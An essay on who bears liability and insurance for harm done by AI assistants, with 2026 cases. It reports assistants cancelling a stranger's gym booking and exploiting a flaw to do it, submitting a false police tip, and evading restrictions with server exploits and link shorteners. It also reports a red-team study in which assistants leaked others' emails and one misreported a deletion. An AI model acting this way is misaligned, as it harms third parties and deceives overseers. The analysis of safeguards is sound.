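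Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*). A shop whose assistant wrongly refuses refunds therefore can't send its customers to the assistant's vendor. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

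The guidance mostly concerns assistants that businesses use to deal with customers. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), research the CMA published the same day, is more relevant to products like dots. It describes a hypothetical service that shops, cancels subscriptions and switches energy suppliers for a customer. One suggested safeguard is "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions", presumably for the business providing the service. A clause making users responsible for all actions does nearly the opposite. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests what the CMA thinks a trustworthy service would offer.

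### The case for disclaimers

Anthropic says in its terms that it wouldn't offer its services on these terms without the limits on liability. This argument has some force because the price is low. A $10,000 loss equals a year's fees from about 42 users who pay $20 a month. How strong the argument is depends on how often serious failures happen. If one user in 100 suffered such a loss each year, full compensation would cost $100 per user, or 42% of the fees. If only one in 10,000 did, it would cost $1 per user.

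Another defence of liability caps is that people use the same assistant for very different things. One subscriber may plan dinners while another connects it to a customer database, yet both may pay $20. The database owner knows what is at stake and can make a backup or buy insurance. Without a cap, the person planning dinners would help pay for the database owner's risk.

Contract law already limits liability for losses that a vendor couldn't have foreseen. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to the engineers who would copy it. The court held that the carrier didn't owe the mill's lost profits, because it had no reason to know that the mill would stand idle. The rule encourages people with unusual stakes to mention them or protect themselves. It also weakens the case for a very low cap on liability, since the vendor already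 has a defence against unforeseeable losses.

A cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent large losses in particular. A $240 cap covers 60% of a $400 loss but only 2.4% of a $10,000 loss. In the earlier example, a five-cent safety check made financial sense for the vendor only if the vendor bore at least about 16% of the losses. This cap would leave enough liability to justify the check if errors cost $400, but not if they were rarer and cost $10,000, though the vendor would still have its reputation to protect.

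### Did the user really agree?

Users can't negotiate these terms. Treude notes that developers may see them only when they create an account, and that the products rarely remind them of their obligations. Anthropic prints its disclaimer in capital letters "to make sure that you see it", but Treude doubts that capitals help developers understand such clauses.

Users don't negotiate these terms, just as customers don't negotiate with an airline or a phone company. Competition can still improve terms if enough customers compare them, but comparing achieves little when all nine providers put responsibility on the user. Someone who objects to a change in OpenAI's terms has to stop using the service.

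A click on "I agree" is reasonable evidence that a user accepts occasional mistakes from a cheap product, but poor evidence that they considered a $10,000 loss and chose to bear nearly all of it. A vendor could find out what users want by offering a higher liability cap for a higher fee. If one user in 10,000 lost $10,000 each year, the extra cover would cost the vendor about $1 per user per year, plus the cost of handling claims.

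### Insurance for businesses

In the United States, many businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another excludes injury and damage from a business's products or finished work.

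Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any trained model able "to create content or responses". The models that run AI assistants fit this definition, but insurers and their customers may still argue over whether a particular loss arose from the model or from something else, such as a badly chosen setting.

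Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, and in July it was still unclear how many would, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them and expected insurers to adopt some version quickly. Until they do, an older policy may cover harm from AI because it doesn't mention AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, argues that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. The insurer Berkley introduced a much broader AI exclusion in 2025 for policies covering directors, people who manage others' money, and professional mistakes.

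Cyber insurance covers losses such as ransom payments and the cost of restoring systems, but many policies are written for cases where somebody broke in. If an assistant deletes records using access its owner gave it, the deletion may not count as a security event. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Even a policy that covers AI may have a low limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

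Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Cowbell will offer a policy to US businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy can apply without a break-in, for example when an assistant exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. It can pay for investigating the incident, correcting the output and defending against claims from other people.

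If a firm's assistant sends $10,000 to a stranger without the approval the firm required, Cowbell's policy may cover whatever the firm can't recover. Coverage is less certain if an employee approved the payment after the assistant misread the invoice, because the policy's cover for lost funds refers to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures. A firm that buys the policy therefore still needs to write down what its assistant is allowed to do, or it will struggle to show that the assistant exceeded those limits.

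### What a private person's insurance covers

Cowbell designed its policy for businesses, and households have fewer options. Standard American home insurance once included a little cover for unauthorised use of a bank card. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Standard Homeowners Endorsements Discussed Part 3* (2024), the 2022 revision removed this cover, but homeowners can add it back with limits starting at $1,000. It might help if a thief used the card, but probably not if the user connected the card to an assistant that then booked the wrong flights.

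Home insurance also usually pays when the policyholder accidentally injures someone or damages their belongings. Standard American policies cover property damage only when the property is physical, so a user whose assistant deletes a brother's thesis probably isn't covered. Some insurers sell personal cyber insurance, but it is generally for attacks and fraud. A user can ask the insurer whether it would pay for a mistake by software the user had authorised.

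### Why insurers struggle to price the risk

Insurers price a policy by starting with the expected loss and adding their expenses and profit. They normally estimate that loss from years of claims. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* notes that insurers don't have much history to work from with AI.

An insurer can't estimate the risk precisely from a small number of customers. If it covers 500 firms for a year without a claim, the yearly risk could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. For a $10,000 loss, the basic price could then be anything from a few cents to $60. By the time the insurer has better figures, the vendor may have replaced the model.

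Lawsuits also don't yet provide much data on how often an assistant pays the wrong person. McMullin says most AI cases so far have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination.

Insurers also need to know who is legally responsible. If courts make the vendor pay for a $10,000 mistake, the user's liability insurer owes nothing, but if they split the loss equally, it owes $5,000. An insurer that can't predict which rule a court will apply has to charge for the uncertainty or exclude the risk. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) reports a warning from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group, that AI agents can make causation and liability harder to trace.

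Investigating a single incident can be difficult too. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by the actuary Li, cites thin records of what assistants did and behaviour that can differ for the same request. An insurer may be unable to tell whether the assistant misread a clear instruction or the user gave a bad one.

Shared models create another problem, because insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. An insurer that covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10,000 loss, should expect about ten claims a year, costing $100,000. If the losses instead come from a 1% yearly chance of a bad update that harms 1,000 firms at once, the average cost is still $100,000 a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 million in a bad year. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events.

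One response is to insure only assistants that the insurer can monitor. Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor companies' assistants, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring could give an insurer both the incident data and the evidence it needs to settle claims. For household assistants, the vendor already has most of those records, so it could share anonymised failure rates with insurers or sell the insurance itself.

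## Harm to people who delegated nothing

Contracts and insurance divide losses among people who chose to deal with each other, but third parties made no such choice. When the letting agency's assistant sent tenants' bank statements to strangers, those tenants had not approved anything, signed a vendor's terms or picked any settings.

An assistant can also harm a stranger while doing exactly what its user wanted. When an assistant books the wrong weekend, the vendor can learn about the error because the user complains. But a user who gets into a full class because the assistant removed somebody else has nothing to complain about, and the vendor's records may show a successful task. The person who was removed may not know that an assistant was involved or whose it was.

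Three cases from 2026 differ in who chose to use the assistant, who could foresee the harm, who could have stopped it, and who told the people harmed.

### The fitness class waitlist

An Australian man, whom the press calls Andrew, used the open-source assistant OpenClaw to book his morning workouts. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the assistant got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waitlist. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. It told Andrew it had "tested" the method and he had moved from fourth to third.

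Andrew asked the assistant to reverse the change, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back." He later had it email the software provider about the flaw.

Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, so many readers doubted the story. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published advice the day after the broadcaster ABC reported the incident. But the agency relied on ABC's report for the facts and didn't describe an investigation of its own.

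### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases, indicating that the sender might know something about a murder listed on the site. Anthropic itself, rather than an outside user, had assigned the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

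CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never been forwarded to them. The harm was small partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. Without the filter, a detective might have spent hours on the tip or raised a family's hopes.

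Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each government agency involved.

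The company didn't name the organisations, both because they had asked it not to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but if any of the data was about private individuals, those people can't learn that from the report. They would have to hear it from the organisation that held their records.

### Other people's email in "Agents of Chaos"

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw assistants on separate virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The team connected them to the chat service Discord, helped them open email accounts, and let them run any command on their machines. Each assistant had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could also message it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the assistants misbehave.

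A researcher accused Ash, another person's AI assistant, of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher then claimed to be running out of time and asked for a file listing recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the emails, Ash also provided nine unrelated emails in full.

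Another assistant, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number contained in an email. When a researcher asked for the email itself, Jarvis returned it with the number included.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, so a single success was enough for their purpose. Newer models may be harder to fool. The experimental mailbox held little that mattered, but a household's mail includes messages from doctors, relatives and friends, who may not know that software reads what they send.

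### Who could have prevented the harm?

| | Fitness class | Police tip | Ash's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose to use the assistant? | Andrew | Anthropic | Ash's owner |
| Who could foresee the harm? | Andrew in part, once the assistant had passed the booking limit | Anthropic, since random web pages include forms that people read | The owner and OpenClaw's developers, since outsiders could message Ash |
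| Who could have stopped it? | The booking software's maker, the model's developer and perhaps Andrew | Anthropic, by blocking submissions to real sites | The owner or OpenClaw's developers, by letting only the owner request mail |
| Who told the people harmed? | Nobody, as far as the published accounts show | Anthropic, 81 days later | Nobody automatically; the owner would have had to notice and write to the senders |

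The company that made the gym's booking software was probably the cheapest cost avoider. It could have checked that the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it, which would have stopped human intruders as well as assistants. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had found the weakness faster than a person would, but hadn't created it.

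That doesn't excuse the other parties. A flaw in a system doesn't entitle anyone to exploit it, and when an assistant tests a suspected flaw on a real customer, the test itself does the harm. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said that the latest models from leading companies would usually refuse to run such a test. If so, model developers can prevent much of this harm through training, even when users run the assistant on their own computers.

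### What public documents offer a harmed stranger

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks, about AI systems that act. They argue that when users stop watching each step, the work of checking moves to the surrounding software and to the people who must find and repair errors afterwards.

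One coder rated how clearly each document described functions such as keeping records or reversing an action, using the ratings "present", "partial", "unclear", "absent" and "not applicable". The coder rated a function "present" only if the document gave explicit evidence and enough detail to recognise what the function did. A way to challenge an action counted only if someone could obtain a review or a remedy, so a feedback form with no described review didn't qualify.

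| What the document clearly described | Documents (of 63) |
|---|---|
| Tools through which the system acts | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check | 4 |
| A way to repair an outside effect | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI decisions that people can contest rather than an assistant that acts. Another 28 documents partially described a way to challenge an action. So of the 30 documents that clearly described effects on third parties, at least 29 didn't clearly describe a way to challenge an action.

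Shi and DiFranzo also argue that affected people often get no notice of an action and no identifier they could quote in a complaint. They didn't rate the documents on either point, so their counts support only the finding about challenges.

No second coder checked the study's ratings, and the study favoured technically detailed documents. A research paper on whether an assistant can book a flight is unlikely to describe a complaints desk. Companies may also have procedures they don't publish, though these wouldn't help a harmed stranger who can't find them.

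### Can users be at fault for steps they never asked for?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions didn't explicitly outline. A user's responsibility can't end at the explicit instructions, because people who delegate a task leave most of the steps open. What the user knew when giving the instruction is a better guide to where that responsibility ends.

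| What the user knows and asks | Negligent? | Guilty of unauthorised access? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a class, with no sign of trouble | Probably not | No |
| Knows the assistant got around a booking limit, then asks to move up a waitlist | Arguably | Probably not, unless the user knew it would break in |
| Knows it removed a stranger, then asks it to do so again | Yes | Probably |

Andrew's second request is the difficult one. Someone in fourth place can move up only if a person ahead leaves or loses their place. Andrew may have imagined an innocent way to move up, such as a perk for regular customers. But if he had noticed that the assistant had already exceeded one limit, he had some warning that it might exceed another.

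The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to use assistants only for low-risk tasks and to review what the assistants do, particularly when other people may be affected. In a negligence claim, a court could treat this advice as evidence of what careful users do. But few tasks seem less risky than booking a fitness class, and asking the user to approve "move up the waitlist" would not have protected the other customer if the screen didn't mention cancelling that customer's place.

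Crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, someone commits the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. A user who merely asks for a class doesn't meet that test.

In the United States, the appeals court in the Amazon case treated the shopper, not the assistant, as the person accessing the website. That reasoning could make a user responsible for the access, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Ignorance may not protect a user who tells an assistant "get me in, and don't tell me how", because American courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge.

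If a developer runs its own assistant, there is no outside user to prosecute. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). Some experts want the company prosecuted, according to the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The prosecutor would have to prove that the company was at fault. For federal offences, Australian law allows the prosecutor to do this by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the crime.

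Even when someone is clearly at fault, few displaced customers would sue over an A$25 class. A regulator could act for all of them if it learned of the pattern.

### Employee, animal or tool

If an assistant counted as an employee, vicarious liability would apply, and the displaced gym customer wouldn't have to prove that Andrew was careless. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the employer is Andrew, who gave the instructions, or the developer, which trained the model and can withdraw it. Also, fear of dismissal or prosecution helps restrain employees but can't restrain an assistant.

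An AI assistant resembles an animal in one respect, because its user can't fully predict or explain its behaviour. Under English law, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of a dog can also be strictly liable for some harm caused by a dangerous trait they knew about. The rule about known traits fits Andrew's second request, which he made after the first sign of trouble.

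The comparison with a dog's keeper fails because the keeper learns about the dog from its own behaviour, while many assistants can share a model. If one assistant removes a stranger from a waitlist, others with the same model may do the same, and the vendor may learn of it before their users do. If each user could wait for their own assistant to misbehave once before having to act, the same flaw could harm a different stranger through each user's assistant.

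Comparing the assistant to a **tool** is closest to current law, and it lets an injured person claim from a careless user and from the maker of a defective product. If the user was careful and the victim can't prove a defect, the victim may recover nothing. The comparison also misses a difference in who makes the choices. A person using a crowbar chooses which door to open, but Andrew gave his assistant a goal and it chose both the method and the victim.

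Anthropic is responsible for the police tip because it both developed the model and set it to work, so that case needs no analogy. For ordinary users and vendors, comparing the assistant to an employee gives the best reason to make a business pay when its assistant replaces staff, since a customer shouldn't lose protection because the business changed how it does the work. Comparing the assistant to an animal is more useful for judging vendors, provided that a vendor that learns of a flaw from one customer's assistant is treated as knowing about it in every assistant that shares it.

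### Notice and identifiers

Legal responsibility gives a vendor little reason to protect strangers who can't find out whose assistant harmed them. If only one victim in ten can trace the harm to the vendor, a vendor that owes full compensation bears a tenth of the losses, which is too little to justify the five-cent safety check in the earlier example.

The simplest remedy is often a message from the service where the harm happened. A booking system could email a customer whenever anyone cancels that customer's place. The customer could then ask for it back, and the message wouldn't need to reveal anything about Andrew.

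A legal duty to notify could cover cases where the service doesn't know that anything is wrong. EU data-protection law already requires organisations to report many personal-data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of them, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. But those rules don't cover a private person's purely household activities, or harm that involves no personal data. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also doesn't make the company discover it sooner, so vendors would also need a duty to look for harm.

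Notifying people about an assistant's mistakes reduces its user's privacy. Someone who reads "J. Patel's assistant opened your message by mistake" learns that J. Patel uses an assistant and that it made an error. Notices about trivial errors could also become so common that people stop reading them, as they do with approval prompts.

Identifiers could help people trace an assistant without publishing its user's name, much as a number plate does for a car:

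1. The vendor gives the assistant an identifier and registers who is responsible for it.
2. The assistant's software attaches the identifier to its requests, with a digital signature that websites can check.
3. The website stores it with each action and gives affected people a reference number.
4. A person with a complaint quotes the number, and the vendor or a regulator looks up the responsible party.

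If every website saw the same identifier, companies could combine their records and track a user from a pharmacy's website to a job site. The vendor could reduce that risk by issuing a different identifier for each website, but it would still hold a sensitive register. Websites could also use identifiers to block assistants, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's, so vendors have a commercial reason to resist identifiers. A police tip site that required identification from everyone could frighten off human witnesses, while one that required it only from software would miss any assistant that didn't send it.

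Open software makes identifiers harder to enforce, because someone who runs OpenClaw at home can remove the code that sends one. Websites could refuse every unidentified assistant, but then hobbyists and small projects would need approval from a registry before their software could use much of the web.

### Action logs and compulsory insurance

Once an identifier has led to the right party, a log of the assistant's actions can show what happened. The log should draw on the connected service's records as well as the assistant's own account. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Ash reported deleting a secret, but Ash's owner could still see the email containing it on the mail provider's website.

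A mailbox assistant's full log would contain other people's messages and could leak. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend limiting who can read logs and how long companies keep them. They suggest that an affected outsider may need to see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and how to seek a correction. A vendor could provide that without revealing the user's whole history.

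Compulsory insurance would help when the responsible party can't pay. Many countries require it for cars, and some also have funds for victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers. If one assistant in 10,000 caused $5,000 of insured harm to strangers each year, claims would average $0.50 per assistant per year. Insurers would probably want activity records to set prices and settle claims, which would expose more of users' private lives. A payout also can't restore someone's place in a class or withdraw a false accusation.

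A commercial vendor could pay for insurance by adding $0.50 to each user's annual price, but a volunteer project with 200,000 users would need $100,000 a year and might have no income. Requiring each user to buy insurance would protect the project's developers, but anyone could run the software without buying any. Responsibility is also harder to assign when several organisations contribute. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an assistant on an open model hosted by a cloud company.

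One compromise would require commercial vendors and businesses that deploy assistants to carry insurance, and charge them a levy to compensate strangers harmed by uninsured or untraceable assistants. Volunteers could keep publishing software, but paying customers would cover some of the harm done by people who chose a free assistant.
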